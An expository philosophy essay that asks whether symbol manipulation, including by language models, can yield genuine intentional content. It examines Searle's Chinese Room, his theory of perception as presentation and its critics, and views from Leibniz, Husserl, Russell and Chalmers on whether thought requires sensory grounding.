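# Can Manipulating Symbols Yield Genuine Intentional Content? Perception, the Chinese Room and Language Models

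## What are intentional content, syntax and semantics?

Intentionality is the property of being about something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the examples of a thought about a piano and a remark about cigars. The term comes from a Latin verb for aiming at a target. An intention to act is just one kind of intentional state, alongside beliefs, fears, memories and perceptions. The modern discussion began with the philosopher Franz Brentano, who claimed in 1874 that every mental phenomenon has an object, something it is about (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). For example, a person who loves must love something, and a person who judges must affirm or deny something.

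A computer program works on symbols, and symbols such as words are about things. Does a machine that runs the right program have thoughts about those things too? John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) gives the best-known argument that it does not. Searle (1932–2025), an American philosopher, imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following rules for the characters, and concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. The programs he was discussing answered questions about short stories set in restaurants. By 2022, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes, language models could write college-level essays and pass exams used to screen applicants to graduate schools and the legal profession. Whether such output has content in the way a person's thoughts do depends partly on what "content" means,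 and people use the word in several ways.

### Believing, wanting and seeing that it is raining

Suppose Mira believes that it is raining. In *Intentionality and Perception*, a study of Searle's theory, Jafarov (2019) divides such a state into two parts. The intentional content is that it is raining, and the psychological mode is believing, as opposed to wanting or fearing. The same content can occur in a different mode, as when Mira wants it to rain or sees that it is raining. Speech divides in the same way. As Gregory (2023) points out, a speaker can assert that 2 + 2 = 4, deny it, or suppose it for the sake of argument, and the content is the same each time.

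A state's content fixes its conditions of satisfaction, meaning what must be the case for the state to succeed. Mira's belief is true, her desire fulfilled and her experience accurate only if it is raining. If it isn't raining, her belief is false but still has the same content. Searle calls any state with such conditions a representation, but he does not mean that Mira has a picture of rain in her head.

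Content also differs from the object that a state is about. Searle (1990), in *Intentionality and its Place in Nature*, gives the example of Robert, who believes that Ronald Reagan is President. Reagan is the intentional object of the belief, and its condition of satisfaction is that Reagan is President. Two states can share an object and still differ in content because they represent it differently. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the ancient Greeks believed that Hesperus rises in the evening and that Phosphorus does not, unaware that both names refer to Venus.

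Beliefs and desires differ in what should change when they don't match the world. If Mira believes that it is raining and it isn't, her belief is wrong and she should drop it. If she wants rain and none falls, nothing is wrong with her desire, and the weather would have to change to satisfy it. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit, which is mind-to-world for beliefs and world-to-mind for desires. Jafarov traces the idea to a story by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical, but they can be wrong in different ways. If the man's list has "butter" and he comes home with margarine, the mistake is in his shopping. If the detective wrote "butter" for the same purchase, the mistake is in the record. Seeing has the same direction of fit as believing, so if Mira seems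 to see rain but the water comes from a neighbour's hose, her experience is inaccurate.

Some mental states do not fit this scheme. Undirected anxiety is not about anything, and Searle does not count it as an intentional state. Sorrow that it is raining has content, but it is neither true nor false and cannot be fulfilled. Searle therefore analyses it as containing a belief that it is raining and a desire that it not be. Jafarov objects that a person can imagine something without any such belief, and that a scientist who assumes a hypothesis takes on no responsibility for its truth. This objection seems sound. Conditions of satisfaction are a good guide to content in the central cases, which matter most for machines, but they do not define it in general.

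### Original, derived and "as if" intentionality

Mira believes it is raining and leaves a note that reads "It is raining." Both her belief and the note are about the weather. The note has derived intentionality because it is about the weather only through the way English speakers use those words. Her belief has original intentionality because it is about rain without anyone having to read it that way. Pictures and signposts also have derived intentionality.

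People describe some things as if they had beliefs and desires, saying that a thermostat "wants" the room warm or that an automatic door "knows" when to open. Searle's explanation is that tools extend human purposes, so people find it natural to attribute human states to them metaphorically. It doesn't follow that the tools have those states. Jafarov reports three later examples that Searle used to separate the cases: a thirsty person, a "thirsty" lawn, and the French sentence "j'ai grand soif". The person has a desire for water. The French sentence has a meaning, but only by convention. The lawn has no desire, original or borrowed, and calling it thirsty is a figurative way to describe how it absorbs water. For Searle, "as if" intentionality is therefore not a weak form of real intentionality.

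The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejects this division. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. A chess computer qualifies because the easiest way to predict its next move is to assume that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are. Searle answered that by this standard everything in the universe would have a mind, since everything behaves with some regularity. Jafarov calls that answer unfair, with good reason, because Dennett asks whether the ascription helps to explain or predict behaviour. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is adds nothing to what physics already predicts.

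Dennett also objects, more fundamentally, that natural selection built human beings as survival machines for their genes, so human intentionality is itself derived, and derived from genes that have intentionality only in the "as if" sense. This challenges the idea that humans have original intentionality. Jafarov replies that "derive" has two meanings here. Human minds derive from evolution in a biological sense, while words derive their meanings from speakers in a semantic sense. Mira's belief is not derived from genes in the semantic sense, because no gene assigned it its meaning.

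That reply seems to answer the point about genes, but it does not explain original intentionality. It tells us only that nobody gave Mira's belief its content, not where the content comes from. The thermostat also needs more discussion, because its state varies with the temperature of the room, and some philosophers base their theories of content on connections of that sort.

### Syntax and semantics

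The syntax of a set of symbols consists of their formal properties, such as shape and order, and the rules that apply to those properties. Semantics concerns what the symbols mean, refer to or make true. When Searle calls symbols "formal", he means only that one can identify them entirely by their shapes.

A small formal system shows the difference. Its syntax consists entirely of three symbols, ○, ● and \*, and four rules, each of which allows a person to replace three symbols with one. Given the string ○ \* ● \* ○, the person works from the left and replaces the first three symbols with ●. This leaves ● \* ○, which the person then replaces with ●.

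On one interpretation, ○ stands for a dry stretch of time, ● for a stretch in which some rain falls, and \* for joining one stretch to the next. On another, ○ stands for any odd number, ● for any even number, and \* for multiplication.

| Rule | As a weather record | As arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| ○ \* ○ → ○ | dry, then dry: a dry stretch | odd × odd = odd |
| ○ \* ● → ● | dry, then rain: a stretch with rain | odd × even = even |
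| ● \* ○ → ● | rain, then dry: a stretch with rain | even × odd = even |
| ● \* ● → ● | rain, then rain: a stretch with rain | even × even = even |

Every rule is true under both interpretations. The string ○ \* ● \* ○ may record a dry morning, a wet afternoon and a dry evening, in which case the answer ● means that it rained that day. It may also stand for a multiplication such as 3 × 4 × 5, with ● meaning that the product is even. A clerk could apply the rules correctly for years without knowing which of these the symbols were about, or that they were about anything. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computing, created a similar situation in 1948 when he wrote a chess program for a person to carry out by hand. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the operator need not know that a string such as "N–QB7" is a chess move, or that there is a game going on.

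Pictures have a similar problem, although they resemble what they depict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a picture of a man walking up a hill, which fits a man walking backwards down it equally well. Yet thinking about a man doing the first is different from thinking about a man doing the second.

The rules of this three-symbol system exclude some interpretations. If ○ means even, ● means odd and \* means addition, the last rule is false, because two odd numbers add up to an even one. Syntax therefore limits what the symbols could mean, and a system with thousands of symbols and more complex rules would limit it further. We can't tell from this toy system whether such limits could ever leave only one interpretation. Someone might also fix the interpretation from outside, by wiring the system to a rain gauge so that ● appears only when water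 falls. Philosophers use the term "grounding" for whatever connects symbols to the things they are about, beyond their connections with other symbols.

A language model uses far more than three symbols, and nobody writes its rules by hand. It is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with an identifying number. The network looks up a list of numbers for each token and puts these lists through many layers of arithmetic, which add information from earlier tokens to each token's list. Researchers call the list at a given step an activation. The network then gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "Take an umbrella, it is", for example, it gives "raining" a high probability and "purple" a tiny one. The program picks a token, adds it to the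 text and repeats the process. Developers first train the network to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. An automatic procedure compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the network's numbers to make that token more probable. Developers then usually train the model further on feedback about its answers. The tokens' identifying numbers are as arbitrary as ○ and ●, since an engineer could renumber the whole vocabulary, and reorder the tables that use the numbers to match, without changing the output.

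### Four meanings of "genuine content"

Suppose a language model prints "It is raining." Someone who asks whether there is genuine content here may be asking any of four things.

- Does the output have a meaning in a public language? It does. English speakers have given these words a meaning, and the words carry it on a screen as they do on Mira's note.
- Does some state inside the system represent rain? An activation might stand for rain, and might get the weather wrong, whatever any reader makes of the printed words.
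- Does the system understand the sentence? A person who reads that a customer found his hamburger burnt and stormed out without paying can tell that he did not eat it, though the story leaves this out, and also knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. Searle, whose example this is, grants that understanding comes in degrees (his own French was better than his German) but puts the computer's share at zero.
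- Does the system consciously grasp the meaning? That would require phenomenal consciousness: there would have to be something it is like for the system to take the sentence in.

An argument can succeed for one of these and fail for another. We learn nothing about the machine from the fact that its words are good English, since a printed calendar has public meaning too. If researchers found an activation that represents rain, they would still have to show that the model understands anything. A proof that the model is not conscious would rule out a conscious grasp of meaning, but it would not rule out inner representation or understanding unless these were shown to depend on consciousness.

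Searle moved between these meanings. His 1980 argument concerned understanding, but thirty years later he said its conclusion was about consciousness and intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument does not directly support this change. One could hold that a program creates understanding without consciousness, or that a robot might have a dog's consciousness, beliefs and desires without understanding any language.

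The first of the two claims in dispute is that perception gives content in a way that symbols do not. Searle defended it in a lecture that Hvorecký and Koťátko published in *Philosophy of John Searle* (2012). When Mira thinks about rain with her eyes shut, she has a representation, and she can shuffle such representations as she likes. When she looks at the rain, she has what Searle calls a presentation. The rain itself seems to be there, now, and she can't shuffle the experience in the same way. Presentations are still representations in his broad sense, since they have conditions of satisfaction, but he contrasts them with mere representations such as beliefs and sentences.

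The second claim is that syntax is insufficient for semantics. Manipulating symbols by their shape, however elaborately, is not enough by itself to give them meaning for the system that manipulates them. Neither claim entails the other. A philosopher could agree that perception is special but think that symbols get their content some other way, or deny that perception is special but still think that syntax is insufficient. The words "by itself" matter because Searle accepted that a machine could think, since he took the brain to be a machine that does. He denied that a machine could think merely because it runs a program.

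## What does it mean for perception to present the world directly?

As part of his direct realism, Searle claims that perception presents things, while beliefs and sentences merely represent them. According to direct realists, a person who looks at a desk sees the desk itself, not an intermediary such as a television picture or a mirror reflection. Representative realists such as Descartes and Locke thought that we perceive only ideas in our own minds, and that a real world exists beyond them. Searle defended direct realism in *Intentionality* (1983), in the Prague lecture that Hvorecký and Koťátko published, and in *Seeing Things as They Are* (2015). His version is unusual because he also holds that perception is a kind of representation, and other direct realists doubt that the two views are compatible.

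### Seeing, remembering and believing

Suppose Mira looks out of her window and sees a yellow station wagon, Searle's standard example. According to Searle's 1983 formula, quoted in *Searle on the Intentional Content of Visual Experiences* (Jafarov, 2015), the content of her experience is that there is a yellow station wagon there and that its being there is causing this very experience. Searle thought the content would be incomplete without the causal clause.

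The causal clause in Searle's formula matters when an experience is right by luck. *The existentialist view (on the content of experience) defended* (de Sá Pereira, 2012) describes a neuroscientist who blocks the signals from a person's eyes and stimulates her visual cortex directly. She seems to see a yellow cube straight ahead, and there happens to be one. Her experience would be accurate if its content were only that there is a yellow cube ahead, but on Searle's formula it is inaccurate because the cube plays no part in causing it.

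A belief in the same fact can be true without being caused by that fact. If a neighbour tells Mira that there is a yellow station wagon outside, her belief is true as long as the car is there, even if the neighbour was guessing. A memory does have to be caused by the thing remembered. But Mira is not directly aware of a car she remembers, as she is of a car she sees, so Searle does not count memories as presentations.

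According to Searle, a presentation differs from these other states basically because Mira experiences the car as causing her experience. He derives several other features of presentation from this, and Jafarov sets them out.

Mira can't detach her experience from the scene and rearrange it as she can her thoughts. Searle says the same of hallucinations, even those the person recognises as such. Mira's experience is always of the here and now. Even someone who knows that a star went out long ago sees it as if it were shining now.

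Seeing is also continuous across space and time, whereas beliefs are discrete. Finally, seeing is more determinate than belief. Mira can believe that Sally has brown hair without believing that it is any particular shade, but when she looks at Sally she sees a particular shade. Searle admits that sight isn't fully determinate, since humans can't see infrared or ultraviolet.

An experience is still a representation in Searle's broad sense, since it has conditions of satisfaction. He adds that it always represents things under some aspect. Miguens (2024) traces this claim to his use of the duck-rabbit, a drawing that a person can see as a duck or as a rabbit although the lines stay the same. Searle thought that all seeing is like this. Wittgenstein, who made the drawing famous among philosophers, thought it would make no sense to look at cutlery and say, "Now I see this as a knife and fork."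 The remark would be odd, but perhaps only because nobody would have supposed otherwise, so it could still be true.

### Is causation part of what Mira sees?

Searle compares seeing with imagining to support his claim that we experience causation. Suppose Mira could form a mental image of the car as vivid as the sight of it. Searle says the two experiences would still differ, because she would experience the image as her own doing and the sight as something the scene forces on her.

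Jafarov makes two objections. First, Mira can end the sight of the car too, by turning her head, so both experiences depend on her will, though through different abilities. Second, if causation had a feel of its own, some element should stay constant between seeing a yellow station wagon and then seeing a big red house, since each object causes the experience of it. Jafarov finds no such element. Searle could reply that he does find one, and more introspection seems unlikely to settle the dispute. But Jafarov's first objection weakens the argument from imagination. Mira's inability to choose what she sees shows that something other than her will controls the experience, but not that the experience represents what controls it.

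Other critics find the causal clause too elaborate. The philosopher Michael Tye objects that when he sees a tomato, his experience is about the tomato and not also about itself. Tyler Burge objects that few perceivers could have the sophisticated thought that the clause describes. According to de Sá Pereira, Searle replies that a perceiver neither needs to know about the causal relation nor sees it. She sees the car, and the causal relation is one of the conditions for her experience to be accurate. This answers Burge's worry about infants and animals, but it makes the clause harder to justify. If Mira neither sees the causal relation nor thinks about it, and it doesn't help her tell apart things she otherwise couldn't, there is little reason to say that her experience represents it.

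In his 2015 article, Jafarov assigns the object's presence to the psychological mode instead of the content. He argues that when Mira stops looking at the car and starts to remember it, the content can stay the same even though the car is no longer present to her senses. Whatever changes while the content stays the same belongs to the mode. Searle would deny that the content stays the same, so this argument does not refute him. Still, the critics can accept that Mira sees the car only if it acts on her eyes, without including that condition in the content. They can treat it as a fact about what seeing is, much as it is a fact about remembering that the remembered event happened in the past.

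### One car or its twin

Two cars can look exactly alike, which raises what Searle called the problem of particularity. He imagined a distant planet identical to ours down to the last particle. While Mira looks at her car, her twin there looks at a car that matches it in every respect. If the content of each experience is just that there is a yellow station wagon ahead, the two experiences have the same content, and either car would make both accurate. But Mira's experience is about the car in her street, so her twin's car can't make it accurate.

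The causal clause was meant to solve this. Mira's experience is accurate only if the car causing that experience is a yellow station wagon, and the same goes for her twin's experience and the car causing it. Since these are two experiences with two causes, they have different conditions of satisfaction even though everything looks the same to both of them. The philosopher Kent Bach objects that this account identifies the car by description, as whatever is causing this experience, when the causal connection alone should determine which car the experience is about.

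Suppose someone replaces the car with a perfect duplicate while Mira blinks. If the content of her next experience is only that a yellow station wagon is there, the experience is accurate. That seems right, because she is seeing a yellow station wagon, though a different one. But she may also see it as *her* car. In the lecture that Hvorecký and Koťátko published, Searle explains this as recognition, in which a person sees the car as the same one that caused a long series of her earlier experiences. The duplicate did not cause Mira's earlier experiences, so if she sees it as her car, her experience is inaccurate, although she cannot notice the error.

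Searle's content can therefore single out one car, but only with help from the car's actual history, because things look exactly the same to Mira and her twin. de Sá Pereira takes the object out of the content, which seems the natural conclusion. On his account the content works like the predicate "is a yellow cube straight ahead", which is true or false only when applied to something. The circumstances supply the object it applies to, which is whatever in the perceiver's field of view is causing her experience. This account gives the same verdicts as Searle's formula without requiring experiences to represent their own causes. It also means that we perceive a particular object by standing in a real relation to it, as Searle's rivals among the direct realists have always emphasised.

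### The Bad Argument

Searle thought nearly every great philosopher since Descartes had rejected direct realism because of one mistake, which he named the Bad Argument. Jafarov quotes the argument in six steps. Here is how it applies to Mira and the car.

1. Mira could have a hallucination of the car in which her subjective experience was exactly the same as when she sees it.
2. Since the experience is the same, whatever account we give of one case we must also give of the other.
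3. In both cases she is aware of something.
4. In the hallucination this can't be a material object, because there isn't one. It must be something mental, which philosophers have called an idea, an impression or a sense datum.
5. By step 2, she is aware only of sense data when she sees the car as well.
6. So nobody ever sees a material object.

Searle accepts the first step but rejects the third, because "aware of" has two senses. When a person presses her hand hard on a desk, she is aware of both the desk and a pain in her hand. She is aware of the desk in the intentional sense, in which the object is distinct from the awareness of it. Searle calls her awareness of the pain constitutive, because it simply consists of the pain. When Mira hallucinates a car, she is aware of nothing in the intentional sense. She is "aware of" her experience only in the constitutive sense, which just means that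 she has it. Concluding that she perceives a mental object confuses the two senses.

Searle finds the same mistake in A. J. Ayer, who wrote that a traveller who sees a mirage is not having an experience of nothing, because the experience has a definite content. Searle answers that it is an experience of nothing, because it has a content, that there is an oasis, but no object. He objects in a similar way to the argument that science has shown we see only the last effects of light on the nervous system. An account of how light from the car produces Mira's experience explains how she sees the car, and doesn't show that she sees the experience instead.

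Jafarov doubts that "aware of" is ambiguous in step 3. Hallucinations are also about things, even if those things don't exist, so a defender of the argument can use the intentional sense throughout. He offers a better diagnosis, that step 2 doesn't support step 5. The two cases share the experience but not the object, so even if we must give the same account of the experience in both, nothing follows about the object. Suppose Mira writes "The parcel is on the step" on two days, and on the second day a thief has already taken the parcel. The notes have the same words and only the first was true when she wrote it, but nobody would infer that both were about ink.

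Searle's positive account brings him closer to sense data than he would like. He asks the reader to shut her eyes and cover them with a hand. She no longer sees anything, but she still has something like a dark area with yellow patches. He calls this the subjective visual field and distinguishes it from the objective visual field, which is everything she could see from where she is. He insists that nothing in the subjective field can be seen, because what goes on there *is* the seeing. Charles Travis, who reviewed the 2015 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, replies that Searle still needs there to be truths about what goes on in this field, and needs the same things to recur there on different occasions. That makes them objects of awareness in some sense, even if "see" is the wrong verb, and a believer in sense data might happily give up that verb. This doesn't prove that Searle believed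 in sense data, since a person can have the same kind of headache twice without perceiving an inner object. But he still has to explain how events in this private field come to be about a car.

### How an experience gets its content

A sentence gets its conditions of satisfaction from convention, but no convention gives Mira's experience its content, so something else must. In 1983 Searle thought that the experience has its content because it is an experience of seeming to see a yellow car, and that there was nothing more to explain. By 2015 he had decided that this explanation was circular.

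Searle rejects two traditional accounts of what makes an experience an experience of something yellow. The first is that the experience resembles the yellow thing, but experiences have no colour, and nobody can look at one to check for a resemblance. The second is that the yellow thing causes the experience. He replies that if red objects always gave him a pain, the pain still wouldn't be about red.

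His own answer also relies on causes, but it starts with the object and works back to the experience, so he calls it the backward road. Part of what it is for something to be yellow, he says, is that it can cause experiences like *this*. The connection between the colour and the experience therefore belongs to the essence of yellow, whereas in the case of the pain it would be an accident. Mira's experience is about yellow because she experiences it as caused by something, and having the power to cause such experiences is what makes a thing yellow. He avoids saying that yellow is what *looks* yellow, because to look yellow is to look as if one is yellow, and that is what needed explaining.

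Colour and shape are basic on this account, because we don't see them by seeing anything else. More complex features depend on them. To see that the car is hers, Mira has to see that it is a car of a certain make. That requires seeing that it is a car, which in turn requires seeing that it has a certain shape and colour. We see distance through a learned skill. In a view of railway tracks, the lines get closer together towards the top, and someone who has mastered perspective sees them, without making an inference, as parallel tracks running into the distance.

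The account works best for colour. Jafarov points out that violet looks more like red than like blue, though its wavelengths are close to those of blue and far from those of red. Colour experience evidently doesn't simply track wavelength, so it makes some sense to say that it represents a power to affect us. But Searle extends the account to straight lines and other shapes, which is harder to believe, because a straight edge seems to have its shape whether or not it could look any way to anyone.

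A review of the book in The Philosophers' Magazine argues that the account conflicts with another of Searle's beliefs. Suppose scientists keep a brain alive in a vat while a computer sends it exactly the signals that Mira's brain receives. Searle holds that this brain would have the same experiences as Mira, with the same content, and that most of its beliefs about its surroundings would be false. But on the backward road, being yellow consists at least partly in having the power to cause this kind of experience. For the brain in the vat, some state of the computer has that power, so the brain's experience seems to be about the computer and to be accurate.

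Searle could reply that yellow is what causes such experiences in normal perceivers in normal conditions. Then the computer would not be yellow, and the brain would be wrong. But the brain's experiences are exactly like Mira's, so nothing in them settles whose conditions count as normal. If ordinary human life settles it, something outside the experience helps to fix its content. If the brain's own circumstances settle it, the brain is right about its world and doesn't share Mira's content. Either way, what an experience is like isn't enough to fix what it is about, and Searle wanted it to be enough.

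The same review also questions the word "direct". If experience represents the car only as having certain powers to affect Mira, it leaves out what the car is like apart from those powers. Even on a theory that claims perception puts her in contact with things as they are, she would then learn mainly how they affect her. Searle's phrase "at least in part" allows yellow to be more than such a power, but by his own account the experience itself cannot determine the rest.

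### Perception as a relation

Some philosophers respond to these difficulties by denying that perception is a representation. Naive realists such as John Campbell and M. G. F. Martin hold that when Mira sees the car, the car itself is part of her experience. Searle also called his own view "naive realism", but he held that the experience is in the head and the car causes it.

In *Perception and Representation*, Alston (2005) defends a related view that he calls the Theory of Appearing. It holds that to have a perceptual experience is for some object to appear to the subject in a certain way, and that this relation can't be analyzed further. On this theory, if the car looks yellow to Mira, the car exists, whereas she could have a belief about a car that doesn't exist. And if Hesperus looks bright to her, so does Venus, because Hesperus is Venus and the same object appears to her whatever we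 call it. Beliefs don't work this way, since the ancient Greeks could believe something of Hesperus and deny it of Phosphorus, which is also Venus.

Alston's arguments against representation don't depend on his own theory. One is that experience does not seem to represent anything. Another is that it lacks the concepts he thinks a state needs in order to represent that something is so. His central argument is directed at philosophers such as Fred Dretske and Tye, who say that what an experience is like simply *is* its representing things in a certain way. If that were true, no experience could be like that without representing things that way. But Alston claims that an experience just like Mira's could have occurred without presenting any state of affairs. This claim also contradicts Searle, who says that an experience of red could not be that very experience if it weren't one of at least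 seeming to see something red. Neither man gives much reason for his position on this point. Searle would also deny that representation requires concepts, and he cites a dog digging for a bone as a creature that experiences causes and identifies objects without any philosophy.

Travis argues against the idea that seeing has conditions of satisfaction. If the car isn't there, Mira didn't see it, so she can't have seen it unsuccessfully. Dretske (2012) makes the same point in *The Intentionality of Perception* with the example of someone who sincerely says that she sees a yellow station wagon but is wrong. Searle can agree, because he assigns the conditions of satisfaction to the visual experience, which Mira could have whether or not she was seeing anything. The disagreement is then over whether seeing and hallucinating have such an experience in common.

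Philosophers who say there isn't are called disjunctivists, because they think that when it seems to Mira that she sees a car, *either* she is seeing one *or* she is in a state of some fundamentally different kind. Searle thinks they make the same mistake as the Bad Argument. He says they assume that anything common to the two cases would have to be what Mira perceives, and so they deny that anything is common. This is unfair because, as Jafarov shows, they can allow that seeing and hallucinating have features in common. Martin claims that no experience of fundamentally the same kind as Mira's seeing the car could have occurred without an object for her to be aware of.

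Searle also replies that the common experience is not a hypothesis anyone could refute. In a thought experiment, he can simply stipulate a hallucination that is indistinguishable from seeing *because* it has exactly the same subjective features. Travis answers that a stipulation has to make sense before it can settle anything, and that the dispute is about whether it makes sense to speak of such features apart from the objects seen. Travis is right. A philosopher who thinks the car is part of the experience of seeing it will think Searle has stipulated something impossible, because the hallucination does not include the car.

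Jafarov suggests that evidence would serve Searle better, and some exists. Patients with Bonnet's syndrome have hallucinations, and Searle cites one who said they were the same as experiencing real things. In another study, patients reported that hallucinated objects looked ordinary and fitted realistically into their surroundings. These reports support the claim that a person can't always tell hallucination from perception. Disjunctivists don't deny this and, as Miguens explains, take it to show a limit on how well people know their own minds. Failing to tell two experiences apart doesn't show that they are the same kind of experience.

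Naive realists face a harder question. Suppose the neuroscientist gave Mira's brain exactly the activity it has when she sees the car. If that activity is enough for the hallucination, it ought to be enough for the same experience when the car is there, since the brain is doing the same thing. It is then unclear what the car contributes beyond causing the experience. Alston says that something appears to a person who hallucinates a pink rat, although it isn't a rat, and he admits that hallucination is a problem for his theory. Naive realists still have to explain what happens when the object is missing, while Searle has not explained how an experience in the head fixes its own content.

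### What "direct" can mean

"Direct" can safely mean that Mira sees the car without first perceiving something else, such as a mental picture of it. Searle and the naive realists both accept this, and the failure of the Bad Argument removes the main reason for doubting it. Light, eyes and nerves still come between the car and her experience, and the experience can still depend on learning. Searle himself uses a learned skill to explain how we see distance, and he thought that the front of a house looks different to someone who believes it is only a film set. Direct seeing also doesn't make Mira infallible, since from the inside she may be unable to tell that she is hallucinating. The naive realists mean something stronger by "direct", that the object is part of the experience, which is still in dispute.

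If the naive realists are right, perception differs in kind from any use of symbols, because seeing the car isn't representing it. On Searle's theory, it is less clear that perception differs in kind. Determinacy and continuity come in degrees, and a long enough description could specify the exact shade of Sally's hair. Sentences can also be about the here and now, since the content of "It is raining here now" depends on when and where someone uses it.

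Detachment looks more like a difference in kind. Mira can write that sentence on a dry day, deny it, or suppose it for the sake of argument, but she can't have the corresponding experience without it seeming to her that rain is falling. Gregory argues that this is due to the contents of at least some perceptual experiences, and not just to Mira's attitude towards them, because any state with such a content must be one in which things seem to the subject to be a certain way. If Gregory is right, such contents can't occur in a mere supposition, and no sentence has a content of exactly that kind.

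Mira's experience also differs from the sentence in that its content doesn't depend on convention, but the same is true of her belief that it is raining. She can hold that belief with her eyes shut in a windowless room, and it still has original intentionality. So a state can have content of its own without the special features of presentation, unless beliefs derive their content from perception.

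## Does thought depend on perception for its content?

Mira can believe that it is raining while she sits in a windowless room, but she has seen and felt rain before. Perhaps her belief is about rain only because of those experiences. David Hume held something like this when he wrote that all our simple ideas first come from impressions, his word for sensations and feelings. On this view, a thought has content only if it ultimately connects to perception, so a computer with no senses could shuffle symbols forever without any of them being about anything.

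If thought depends on perception for its content, perception must be part of what makes Mira's thought a thought about rain. The fact that she learned about rain through her senses doesn't establish this. She also needed food to grow up and have beliefs, and nobody supposes that food gives those beliefs their content.

### Calculating without picturing

In *Meditations on Knowledge, Truth and Ideas* (1684), Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz observed that a person thinking about a chiliagon, a polygon with a thousand equal sides, usually uses the words "side", "equality" and "thousand" without thinking about what those things are. The words' meanings are only dimly present to her, but she remembers that she knows them and so doesn't stop to explain them to herself. Leibniz called this "blind or symbolic thinking" and found it in algebra, arithmetic and almost everywhere else.

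When Mira multiplies 37 by 24 on paper, she writes 148 and 740, adds them and gets 888, without picturing 37 rows of 24 things. At each step she follows a rule about digits and columns, much as the clerk in the three-symbol system follows rules about ○ and ●.

Leibniz contrasted symbolic thinking with intuitive thinking, in which a person keeps all the parts of a notion in mind at once. Intuitive thinking in this sense does not involve seeing. To think intuitively about a chiliagon, Mira would have to analyse the notion into simpler ones and hold them all in mind together. The analysis ends with basic notions, which she can grasp only intuitively because they have no parts for words to stand in for. But Leibniz thought that nobody can explain red to a blind man, and that the only way to give someone the notion is to show him the colour or remind him of a similar one. So he thought that some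 notions depend on the senses, but he did not base all symbolic thought on perception.

Blind thinking is risky because it can contain a contradiction we don't notice. Leibniz's example is the fastest possible motion. If the rim of a wheel moved at that speed, and one spoke were extended beyond the rim, the end of the spoke would move faster than the rim, so the rim's speed wouldn't be the fastest possible. We understand the phrase "the fastest motion" and may believe we have an idea of it, but no such idea is possible. Leibniz concluded that people can have understanding "of a sort" without having the idea.

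If people also calculate blindly, how does Mira differ from a machine that multiplies? Leibniz's account suggests that she could stop and explain her symbols, while the clerk could not. But she relies on remembering that she has an explanation, and the example of the fastest motion shows that people can be wrong about that. A machine might also be able to explain its symbols. A language model can define a chiliagon, then a side, then a line, and continue for as long as someone keeps asking. If its definitions don't amount to understanding, it must be because they lead only to more words, whereas Mira's eventually lead to something other than words.

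### From empty thoughts to seeing

Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience, described how perception can fulfil a thought. Suppose Mira says, from inside her room, that there is a yellow station wagon in the street. In the sixth of his *Logical Investigations* (1901), Husserl called a thought like hers an empty intention, because nothing in her present experience shows her the car. When she goes outside and sees the car, it appears to her as the thing she meant, and seeing it fulfils the intention. If she finds a blue van instead, what she sees conflicts with what she meant.

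*Presence and Absence in Expression* explains that, on Husserl's classic account, the mental act that gives words their meaning is always empty of perceptual content. It stays the same whether or not a perception of the thing meant accompanies it. On this view, Mira's words don't get their meaning from the experience that would fulfil them. She understood her sentence before she went outside, and seeing the car gave her knowledge that it was true. Some meanings can't be fulfilled at all. For example, "round square" has a meaning, which is how we know there are no round squares. Nobody sees anything that corresponds to "and" or "is", so Husserl proposed that a further kind of intuition, which builds on perception, fulfils them.

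Husserl also found emptiness within perception. When Mira sees the front of the car, she takes it to have a back, which she can't see. So even in Searle's favourite example of presentation, part of what she takes to be there isn't given to her. According to *Husserl's Theory of Signitive and Empty Intentions in Logical Investigations* (2020), Husserl mistakenly classed this emptiness in 1901 with the way words mean things, and he corrected himself in revisions of 1913 and 1914. The correction seems right, since a cat presumably expects a sofa to have a far side but has no words for it.

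Husserl explains how a thought and a perception can fit each other, but not how the thought came to be about a car while it was still empty. An empiricist will say that it must have got its content from earlier perceptions.

Bertrand Russell came closer to saying this. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) he held that we can understand a proposition only if we are acquainted with everything that makes it up. By acquaintance he meant direct awareness, without inference. Mira never met Otto von Bismarck, but she can think of him as the first Chancellor of the German Empire, as long as she can trace this description back to things she is acquainted with. Russell's reason was that nobody can make a judgement without knowing what it is about.

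There is a good argument for part of this. If Mira explained every word with other words, her explanations would be circular or never end, so some of her concepts must have content that doesn't come from definitions. It doesn't follow that this content comes from the senses. Russell himself thought that we are acquainted with our own thoughts and feelings, and with universals such as whiteness and the relation of one thing coming before another. A being without senses might at least be acquainted with its own thoughts.

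Definitions might also end in inference rather than acquaintance. Mira is ready to infer "it is cold" from "it is raining and it is cold", and to infer the whole sentence from its two parts. That may be all it takes for her to mean *and* by "and", and it is hard to say what she would also need to perceive.

### A thinker with no senses

David Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, argues that a being could think without ever having been able to sense anything. He is responding to a common argument that language models have no genuine thought because they have no senses and genuine thought requires senses. He mainly disputes the second premise. To be fair to those who accept it, he defines sensing broadly, to include anything that involves input from the outside world, sensory experience or image-like representation, as well as senses of one's own body.

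The premise has to apply to every possible thinker, but many who accepted it for human beings did not go that far. Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas thought people need the senses to think, but angels don't. In the eleventh century, Avicenna imagined a man created fully grown and floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that they don't touch. Avicenna thought this man would affirm that he existed without being aware of any body. Chalmers points out that the floating man could still see if someone uncovered his eyes. Chalmers's own "pure thinker" has never had any senses and can't form mental images.

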